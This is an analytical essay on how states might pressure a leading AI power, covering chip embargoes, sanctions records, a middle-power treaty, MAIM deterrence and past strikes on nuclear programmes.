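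*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, reaches a more pessimistic result. In Root's basic game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. The two RAND studies differ on whether repeated play helps, but both find that states need to fear a shared disaster, or at least take it seriously, before cooperation looks attractive.

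In the formula, a promise to share would raise *B*, the payoff for coming second, provided the other side believed it. If the United States and China agreed to divide the benefits so that *A* was 7 and *B* was 5, the gain from accelerating would fall from 2.4 to 0.6, and a fairly small shared danger would be enough to make restraint stable. But the RAND model treats the two countries as equals. A leader that already has a 90% chance of coming first can expect 9.2 if *A* is 10 and *B* is 2, before subtracting any losses from racing. Accelerating could add at most 0.8, so the leader would give up fairly little by accepting a slower pace. Sharing until both countries had an even chance would lower its expected payoff by 3.2.

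## Trade and financial pressure

The most advanced AI depends on machines, chips, memory and customers in many countries, so even a leader with no reason to fear an attack is vulnerable to trade pressure. Those countries' governments could cut off access until the leader agreed to share or destroy its capability. How much this would hurt depends largely on what the leader already has.

### What other states could withhold

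If the United States is the leader, most of its key suppliers are companies in friendly countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for that process. Taiwan's TSMC makes most AI chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data. China's leverage lies in minerals. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

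| What others could withhold | Who controls it | When the United States would feel the loss | What would soften it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The Netherlands and Japan | Months for parts and servicing, years for new factories | Machines already in American factories |
| AI chips | Taiwan | Weeks for new deliveries | Installed chips, TSMC's factories in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Weeks to months | Stocks, some American-owned production |
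| Rare earths, gallium and germanium | China | Weeks to months | Stockpiles, purchases through other countries |
| Customers | The European Union, Japan, India and others | Days for share prices, several quarters for revenue | A large home market, government money |
| Finance | Foreign investors and central banks | Days | The Federal Reserve and American buyers |

The timings are rough judgments. Financial pressure would be the fastest, but governments would find it hard to direct. In April 2025, Trump paused most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, as investors sold American government bonds, but no foreign government had organised the sale. A government that sold its American bonds to apply pressure would lose money on them, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could buy them.

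A chip embargo would have little immediate effect on the AI systems a leader already runs, because the chips in its data centres would keep working, usually for several years. If the world's AI compute doubled in a year and an embargo sent every new chip elsewhere, the American share would fall from 72% to 36%, but the country would still have as much compute as it started with. Other states would also need data centres for the new chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

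The leader could also move chips from serving customers to research. If foreign governments banned its AI services, they would cut its income but free some of its compute for building the next system.

The leader could eventually replace its suppliers. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) concludes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme, but that the superpower would probably develop a domestic supply chain within "a handful of years". An embargo would therefore do the most damage after the leader began to run short of chips and before it could make enough of its own. If AI progress were very fast, the leader might no longer need the chips by the time supplies ran short.

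The suppliers depend on the United States as well. American companies make much of the software for designing chips and many of the machines in Taiwanese and South Korean factories, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that it builds in San Diego. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, so either would take a grave risk by cutting off the United States.

The United States has tried this kind of pressure on China. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added controls in 2023. Four years after the first US restrictions, Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. The gap might be smaller without the controls, but China has not given up and has invested heavily in making its own chips.

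In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) distinguishes sanctions, which hurt a country's economy so that its government will change its behaviour, from economic warfare, which weakens its military power directly. A strategic embargo is a narrow form of economic warfare that denies the target particular goods to delay its weapons. Cutting off the leading nation's supply of chips would be both a sanction and a strategic embargo. It would succeed as a sanction only if the nation gave in, but as an embargo it could slow the nation's progress without its consent, leaving more time for coercion.

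### How often sanctions work

The best-known study of sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), examined 174 cases from the First World War to 2000 and divided some of the longer ones into several episodes. It counted an episode as a success if the states imposing sanctions achieved at least part of their goal and the sanctions contributed substantially to that result. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* extended the count to 2014 and found success in about a third of 224 episodes. The success rates in the table come from the longer count and the durations from the 2007 book.

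| Goal | Successes, 1914–2014 | Average length of successes | Average length of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 23 of 46 (50%) | 3.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 29 of 90 (32%) | 5.4 years | 8.0 years |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1.3 years | 6.1 years |
| Weakening military potential | 10 of 32 (31%) | 6.2 years | 11.7 years |
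| Other major policy change | 10 of 36 (28%) | 3.7 years | 9.8 years |
| All goals | 76 of 224 (34%) | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Sanctions meant to weaken a country's military potential are the closest category to taking away a dominant AI capability. Successful sanctions in this category lasted the longest, more than six years on average. The category includes the two World Wars, when sanctions accompanied some of the heaviest fighting in history.

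Pape argues that these success rates overstate how well sanctions work. He reviewed an earlier edition of the study, which reported 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the 40. He found that force, used directly or indirectly, had settled 18 of the others. In eight there was no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not cases of economic sanctions, and three were unclear. His count reduces the success rate from about 35% to 4%. Pape and Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, later continued the argument in an exchange that includes *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

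The two sides differ partly because Hufbauer and his colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they succeeded on their own. Pape's stricter test is more relevant to a nuclear-armed AI leader, since other states could not easily back their sanctions with a believable threat of invasion. A more recent summary, CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), puts the academic consensus on the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and 20% for most narrowly targeted ones, but it counts any meaningful change in behaviour as success.

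Pape also explains why governments hold out. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they regard as the national interest, and a modern state can find substitutes for many of the goods it loses. Where it can't, its rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents or people with little power. The American government could shift some of the burden by reserving scarce chips for its most important AI projects.

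Judging by some patterns in the data, sanctions would be more likely to work against the United States than against China. Sanctions worked in 46% of cases where the two sides had been on cordial terms, but in only 19% where they had been antagonistic. They also worked more often against democracies than against autocracies. Dutch or Japanese sanctions on the United States would have both advantages, while sanctions on an AI leader in China would generally have neither.

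The size of the United States is a much greater problem, because sanctions, like military threats, have usually come from the stronger side. In the median case, the sanctioning state's economy was about 105 times as large as the target's. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) finds that, by its own measure of trade power, the sanctioning side was the more powerful one in 148 of 161 episodes where a single country imposed the sanctions and 22 of 24 where a coalition did. A coalition of middle powers acting against the United States would also have to expect retaliation against its weakest members. The same study describes how Russia retaliated against one or two of the smaller countries in a coalition that had sanctioned it.

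A large country outside the coalition could undo much of the coalition's economic pressure. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models the sanctions on Russia and finds that an alliance with India and China halves Russia's losses. This version of the model fits the trade data best. If the United States led in AI, Chinese companies could supply it with minerals that others withheld, or buy its exports. They would have little reason to do so if Beijing feared American dominance, so China might be more useful to this coalition than it was to the countries sanctioning Russia.

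Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, against 1.6% for failed ones, excluding the extreme case of Iraq. A leading nation that lost 3.3% a year for three years would lose about a tenth of one year's income. If its government valued winning the AI race at only one year's income, it should still accept that loss to raise its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A government that expected lasting dominance would value winning at many times one year's income.

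### Suez and the rare-earth truce

Economic pressure has occasionally worked within weeks. In the autumn of 1956, Britain and France secretly planned with Israel to retake the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised in July. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, and British and French troops began landing on 5 November. The American president, Dwight Eisenhower, wanted them to leave.

Britain kept the pound at a fixed rate of about $2.80. Investors who expected the rate to fall were selling pounds, and the Bank of England had to spend its dollars buying them. The American government refused to help and blocked Britain from borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It also held back emergency oil supplies, which Britain needed because the fighting had closed the canal.

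Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, warned the cabinet about the reserves on 6 November, and Britain agreed to a ceasefire that day. The reserves fell by $279 million in November, to just under the $2 billion that the Treasury considered the minimum. On 3 December, four weeks after the first landings, the government announced that it would withdraw. The IMF approved $1.3 billion in support a week later, and the last British troops left before Christmas.

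Besides financial pressure, Britain faced vague Soviet threats to use rockets, condemnation of the invasion by most of the United Nations, and a divided public at home. France faced much of the same hostility abroad but wanted to go on fighting. It had arranged credit from the IMF in October, so it was less exposed to American financial pressure. This difference suggests that money was an important reason for Britain to stop, though France also felt more strongly about defeating Egypt because of its war in Algeria.

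China's pressure on the United States in October 2025 is closer to the AI case, because the dispute was over advanced technology. In late September, Washington had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of Chinese companies already subject to them. On 9 October, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reports that the controls covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

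Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, three weeks after China's announcement. China formally suspended the October controls on 7 November and said the suspension would last until 10 November 2026 (Chen and Woo, *China announces one year suspension of expanded rare earth export controls*, 2025). In return, Washington promised to suspend its new rule on subsidiaries (FDD, *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control*, 2025). It also dropped the 100% tariff and extended its pause on some other tariffs (Fortune, 2025).

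The controls caused trouble before they took effect. Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year* notes that they were due to start on 8 November, but exporters held back shipments because they were unsure which licences they would need. American manufacturers also knew what a shortage would be like, because China's April restrictions on seven rare earths had briefly stopped work at some car factories.

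The pressure continued during the truce. In November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated. It has also suspended a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. Exporters still need licences and may not supply the American military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). American officials complained in November that China had not fully kept its promises on rare earths. China can keep the threat in place during the talks by renewing the suspension for such short periods.

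Both cases moved quickly because one government controlled something the other urgently needed and could not replace within weeks. Neither Eisenhower nor Xi had to assemble a coalition first. Each could also offer prompt relief in return for a decision that the target government could carry out itself.

The concessions were far smaller than deleting a dominant AI system or handing its weights to a rival would be. Britain abandoned an operation that had already gone badly, but kept its army, its alliance with the United States and its nuclear weapons programme. The United States suspended for one year a rule that was about a month old, but kept its main controls on chip sales to China and tightened them in November 2026. A temporary halt to one kind of training run would be a concession of roughly this size.

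### A coalition of middle powers

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed a treaty that would let middle powers put economic pressure on both superpowers. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it would demand inspections and a halt to development rather than a share of the technology.

1. The treaty takes effect once its members represent at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, governments can sign without paying the costs of a confrontation or provoking the superpowers before the coalition has much leverage.
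2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. The treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons provide precedents for treating outsiders differently.
3. Members agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members impose them together, so that any retaliation is spread among them.
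4. The treaty treats the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defence and use force in extreme cases.

The plan relies on a separate system for checking that members obey the ban. One model is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety organisation. That draft assumes the United States and China will lead, whereas the middle-power treaty is meant to bring them in when they are unwilling at first. The treaty's designers hope that as it grows, each superpower will see that joining could badly weaken the other, and that the last one outside will be isolated.

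The threshold for starting is fairly low. On rough current figures, the European Union and India would pass it by themselves, with a little over a fifth of both world GDP and world population. But the coalition's leverage depends more on which countries join than on its size. This one would include the Netherlands, and therefore ASML, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so it could delay new chip factories but not stop the chips and memory already on order.

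Hufbauer and colleagues find that sanctions work better when governments impose them quickly and at full strength. Assembling a coalition after a crisis has begun takes time, so the treaty would have its members agree on the penalties in advance. But those penalties would start mild and increase in stages, which conflicts with the same finding. A leader facing mild export controls could stockpile chips and build factories before the full embargo came.

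A more basic objection is that a leader expecting superintelligence in two to five years will accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. One of the treaty's designers has called this objection reasonable and said it is why the plan includes the claim of self-defence. He would be surprised if governments formed the coalition fast enough to avoid using any of the penalties. If time is short, he hopes the harshest economic measures will slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepare a more serious military deterrent. In effect, he largely accepts that sanctions would not compel a confident leader. Sanctions would then be useful mainly for gaining time, mostly by withholding chips and machines.

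Another objection is that Washington could break up the coalition by offering its members deals or threatening them one at a time. The same designer suggested heavy penalties for members that leave, but he put more weight on persuading their governments that superintelligence would threaten their countries' existence. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the treaty could not survive this pressure because members could not back out gradually and would gain a great deal by defecting. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". Taiwan would probably lose its largest market and its protector at once. Leicht does think governments might use that leverage anyway if AI had made their position bad enough, but by then the leader would need them less.

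### Selling help to the leader

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought proposes that middle powers use the same assets to get a much smaller concession. Countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would help the United States beat China in return for lasting access to the best American AI and to new technology, including military technology. He thinks this bargain is possible because nobody knows which superpower will build superintelligence first, so the United States needs its allies' chips and political support.

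The allies would also make it expensive to cut off their access to AI. They could host secure data centres for American AI companies, buy large stakes in those companies and become important customers. The companies would benefit because a larger market brings higher prices and foreign data centres would give them more bargaining power with their own government. Davidson hopes that access to AI alone might keep the allies prosperous, because much of the value of AI may go to whoever owns the factories, expertise and customer relationships it works with, and most of these are outside the United States.

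If Washington refused, the allies would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Davidson concedes that this is far outside current political debate. The threat would also be hard to believe, because carrying it out would help the only other country likely to dominate the allies, and the United States already claims authority over many foreign sales of equipment that contains American technology. But an ally that could never turn to China would have little to bargain with if Washington denied it access.

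The United Arab Emirates has already made a limited version of this exchange. According to Chatham House, it gave up its aim of full technological independence in return for access to advanced American models and investment in data centres. It had money and energy to offer, and the United States gained from the deal, so this shows only that a leader will sell access when it is paid well. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a riskier form of alignment, the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power backs one superpower and has no protection if that superpower wins and later turns on it.

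Davidson also sees a danger that once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need its allies' chips and could withdraw their access. He suggests that the allies demand kill switches on American data centres while the United States still needs their chips, so that they could destroy the centres if it broke the agreement. He also suggests that they ask for AI systems designed to refuse to help disempower other countries.

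The plan requires much less than the treaty does, which makes it easier for Washington to accept. In its early years it would strengthen the United States, because the allies would keep supplying chips and helping it stay ahead of China. Davidson wants the allies to press for the guarantees from the beginning because their leverage will shrink as the American lead grows.

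## Sabotage and military attack

A state that can hack a data centre's computers or hit it with a missile could act without anyone's consent, whereas Davidson's kill switches would need Washington's. It also wouldn't have to wait for an embargo to take effect. Some strategists think the fear of such attacks could keep any country from trying to dominate the others with AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

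*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the best-known version of this idea and introduced the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting its own destruction in return.

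Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state will try to disable a rival's AI project if it sees that the rival is close to being the only one with superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system may endanger everyone, including the rival. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so the state will act before the project is finished. The rival can foresee this, so it has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, without any treaty.

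They expect a state to escalate roughly in this order:

1. It spies on the rival's projects to learn how far they have advanced.
2. It secretly interferes with them, so that training fails or produces a weaker model.
3. It openly attacks data centres and their infrastructure through computer networks.
4. It attacks data centres physically, a step that Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary.
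5. It widens the conflict and threatens targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. They describe security at most labs as lax and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A leader could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money it would rather spend on the race. Anthropic's isolated computing clusters suggest that some companies have since begun to fix them.

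Several measures are meant to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would explain the steps of escalation in advance, so that a rival didn't mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, agree on which projects were dangerous enough to attack, and leave ordinary AI services alone. Inspections, some carried out by AI systems, would eventually replace much of the spying. States would also avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that others took it as preparation for a rush to build superintelligence.

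MAIM is mainly meant to deter the leading country from taking the next step. It would leave that country with the models, chips and staff it already has. If it worked, the result would resemble the freeze at the mild end of the list of demands, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

### Objections to the threat

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that anyone would believe the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

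Hendrycks and Khoja consider the easier task of sabotaging a particular project, which a state might manage even if it could not destroy a whole industry. But the developer could repair the damage and restart the project, so the attacker would have to keep getting in, probably against better defences each time.

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the line, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

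That comparison helps them less than they think, because everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid, whereas a company can hand over its research to AI gradually and in private. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can talk continually about what they would tolerate, and can use minor sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for talks or warnings to work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years in most projections.

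Even a threat that the leader believes might not stop it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose that finishing the project is worth *V* to the leader, that the chance of finishing despite attacks is *s*, and that a failed attempt costs it *L* more than stopping voluntarily would. The leader should continue if

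*s* × *V* > (1 − *s*) × *L*

If *L* is zero, any chance of success is a reason to continue. If *V* is 10 and *s* is 0.2, the extra loss must exceed 2.5 for stopping to be the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined leader would be slowed by having to pay to protect its project, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions and justify harsher measures. Both replies are arguments for a higher *L*. But much of the extra loss would have to come from the last steps of escalation, and threats to take those steps are the hardest to believe against a country with nuclear weapons.

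Some critics worry more about what happens if rivals do attack. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They argue that the race to superintelligence itself creates the danger of a mistaken attack, and that clear steps of escalation would reduce that danger. They are probably right that poor information would frighten rivals under any policy, but their proposals could still lead to more attacks, because governments would come to regard sabotage as normal and would leave their data centres easier to damage.

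Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state would sabotage a threatening project before it was finished instead of waiting to retaliate. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

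### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney restates the argument as three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker. He defines near-total disempowerment as the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power.

| Premise | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
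|---|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates research | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| If so, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust American promises about what came afterwards | It might fear escalation or expect to catch up |
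| The United States then backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominance | Leaders might refuse to look weak or continue in protected sites |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252), which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months.

He treats the premises as "largely independent", but he doesn't need to. He states the second on the condition that the first is true, and the third on the condition that both are. Their probabilities can be multiplied even if the premises are closely connected, provided that he estimated each probability assuming the earlier premises were true.

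The bigger difficulty is that the 25% measures the chance that China causes a six-month delay and the United States then gives in. The second premise already includes the delay, so by his own figures the chance of the delay alone is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

The calculation also leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the United States holds back because it fears an attack. China would then not have to attack, so the second premise would be false even though the threat had worked. Delaney notes that the United States might decide not to race, at least visibly, if it expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, but he doesn't add this possibility to the total.

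The second and third probabilities also affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Anyone who lowers the third should usually lower the second as well. If all three probabilities were 10 percentage points lower, the product would be 15%, and if they were 10 points higher, it would be 39%. Delaney presents the probabilities as his personal degrees of belief, and nobody has the data to narrow that range.

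These numbers don't measure the chance that the United States would share or destroy its AI, because backing down could mean only accepting a slower pace. Delaney also thinks China would probably have to restrain its own development in return, since sabotaging American AI while racing ahead would likely provoke escalation. The result would be a mutual slowdown, which is easier for a leader to accept than surrender.

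Delaney treats whether MAIM would be desirable as a separate question. Someone who thinks AI can't be made safe without a long pause might accept some physical attacks to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear war would try to avoid them. The two would also want opposite policies. Supporters of MAIM would stop short of the strongest possible computer security, so that rivals could see what was happening and interfere without missiles, while supporters of an American lead would protect the data centres and promise severe retaliation.

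### How likely an attack is, and how to avert one

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over AGI to be unlikely in absolute terms. Their conclusion is closer to Delaney's 42% than it looks, because his figure includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which need not lead to war.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to keep another state from getting one. The leader might therefore attack countries that were catching up. States that planned to coerce the leader would have to protect their own data centres first, and they might hide their progress, which would make them look more threatening.

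The risk of preventive attack depends partly on what leaders believe AGI will do, according to *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of the study. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, Import AI, that advisers who convince government officials that AI will transform the balance of power may also give those officials a reason to attack.

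Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that China might not want to stop the United States. It could let American companies reach AGI first, then steal what it can and try to use the technology better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private lab. Mueller describes three ways a leading country that does fear an attack could avert it.

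**Protect and preempt.** The leader can make an attack seem unlikely to succeed by defending, hiding or strengthening its data centres, or by building spare ones. It can also attack first to destroy a rival's means of attack. Protection is expensive and has to cover a great deal, because an attacker can target whatever is left exposed. Even a low chance of success may not deter an attacker if the attempt costs very little, as some cyberattacks do.

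**Threaten and respond.** The leader can threaten to retaliate, which is cheaper for a country that already has strong armed forces. This should work fairly well against missile strikes, because nobody could launch them at the United States anonymously. It works less well against sabotage that the attacker expects to keep secret. Threatening to destroy the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough, since a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its weaker industry to destroy the leader's.

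**Reassure and reward.** The leader can make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology, opening its projects to outsiders or deliberately leaving its data centres vulnerable. Mueller thinks rewards work best if they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Letting other countries use an AI system on the leader's own machines would meet that condition better than giving them a copy of the weights, which the leader could never take back.

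A leader will probably combine the three approaches, but they conflict in places. It can't protect its data centres as fully as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure others. Technology it shares may also help a rival attack it later. The third approach is the most likely to give other countries a share of the capability, and the leader would decide how much to offer.

David Frelinger and Mueller have since proposed a broader strategy for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. Their goal is to avoid disaster whoever gets ahead, not to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also includes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances between the rivals.

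A leader that could repair its AI industry quickly would have less to fear from sabotage, so other states would find it harder to coerce with threats. Frelinger and Mueller wrote their resilience strategy for the United States, but lagging states could use it too. A lagging state that was confident of surviving an encounter with a much stronger AI power would have less reason to attack it.

American strategists have also begun to discuss attacking China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. His recommendation is more cautious about bombing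 than the headline suggests. He also argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would first have to turn it into wealth and military power. If he is right, a state that falls behind would have more time to respond by other means.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the editorial suggests that an attacker could not yet count on China to treat a strike on its data centres as a limited act of self-defence.

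### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have been sabotaging and bombing nuclear programmes for decades, so the record gives some idea of how much time an attack can buy.

| Attack | What it damaged | Estimates of the delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, June 1981 | A French-built reactor that was not yet running | From several years to none | Began a larger secret programme |
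| Al-Kibar, Syria, September 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Apparently permanent | Denied that it was a reactor and did not retaliate |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | From almost none to two years | Replaced the machines and kept enriching |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | From a few months to two years | Restricted inspectors' access |

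Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single raid, and Iraq never rebuilt it. Supporters of the attack conclude that it kept Saddam Hussein from having a bomb by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. But French technicians and international inspectors were watching the reactor, and it was poorly suited to making material for weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argues that the raid turned a hesitant weapons effort into a determined one. Iraq put far more people and money into secretly enriching uranium, and it may have been only a few years from a bomb when the Gulf War stopped the program in 1991.

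The Syrian case went better for the attacker. Israel destroyed the reactor at al-Kibar and did not publicly admit it until 2018. Its silence allowed President Assad to deny that he had lost anything and to avoid retaliating. Syria cleared the site, and there is no public evidence that the country built another reactor. Syria had relied on North Korean help and had little nuclear industry of its own, so it could not easily start again.

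Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. Obama administration officials estimated that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts saw hardly any lasting effect, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The two groups may have been measuring different things, since Iran could have lost machines it would otherwise have added and still produced more uranium than the year before.

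Israel began a much larger attack on Iran on 13 June 2025. It bombed nuclear sites and killed several leading scientists, and on 22 June the United States joined with its heaviest conventional bombs. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". In an early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that the delay was probably closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

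Part of the disagreement was about what had survived. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Afterwards, inspectors could not confirm where it was. The bombing was quicker than the 2015 agreement and probably did more damage, but it left outsiders knowing less about what remained.

It did not settle the dispute either. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were fighting again, and Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar cites these strikes as evidence that bombing can put AI systems out of action. They show that data centres are now military targets, but Amazon had many other data centres beyond Iran's reach.

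A delay of six months to two years would matter more in AI than it did in Iran, whose nuclear programme had already lasted decades. If China delayed American developers by six months and kept working at its usual pace, it would nearly close its gap of seven to nine months. If the United States retaliated by delaying Chinese developers by six months, the gap would be as large as before.

Reducing the top American labs' compute to the level of the Chinese labs would take far more destruction than Israel's attacks in Iraq and Syria, which each needed to hit only one building. If the American labs have 16 times as much compute, as IFP estimates, an attacker would have to destroy roughly 94% of it. Destroying half would still leave them with eight times as much as the Chinese labs.

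### Destroying data centres without obtaining surrender

Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and making its owner give it up. Bombing a data centre destroys the chips inside it, but attackers need the leading country's cooperation to have every copy of a model deleted, the research ended or another country taught to repeat it. Past attacks give the leading country no reason to cooperate. It has one only if the attackers threaten further attacks and make a believable promise to stop if it complies.

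Syria cooperated more when it was threatened with an attack than when it was attacked. Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007 without making any demands, and Syria admitted nothing and gave up nothing. In 2013 the threat of American air strikes was enough to make Assad agree to surrender his chemical weapons. The comparison isn't exact, because by then his government was weaker and in the middle of a civil war.

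Secret sabotage is less suited to compelling a leader than to deterring one. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the risk of sabotage may deter a leader even if it can't tell who is responsible. But a leader can't meet a demand unless it knows who is making it and what would end the attacks. An attacker that reveals itself can set terms, but it loses the secrecy that makes sabotage safer than a missile strike.

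The leader would also keep much of its capability even after a successful attack. Its researchers could store copies of the weights far from the data centre that produced them, and a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. The country might struggle to build a successor, but it could still use its best existing model to plan a defence, design weapons or break into the attacker's computers. An attack would therefore achieve more before training was complete than afterwards, if the attacker could recognise the right moment.

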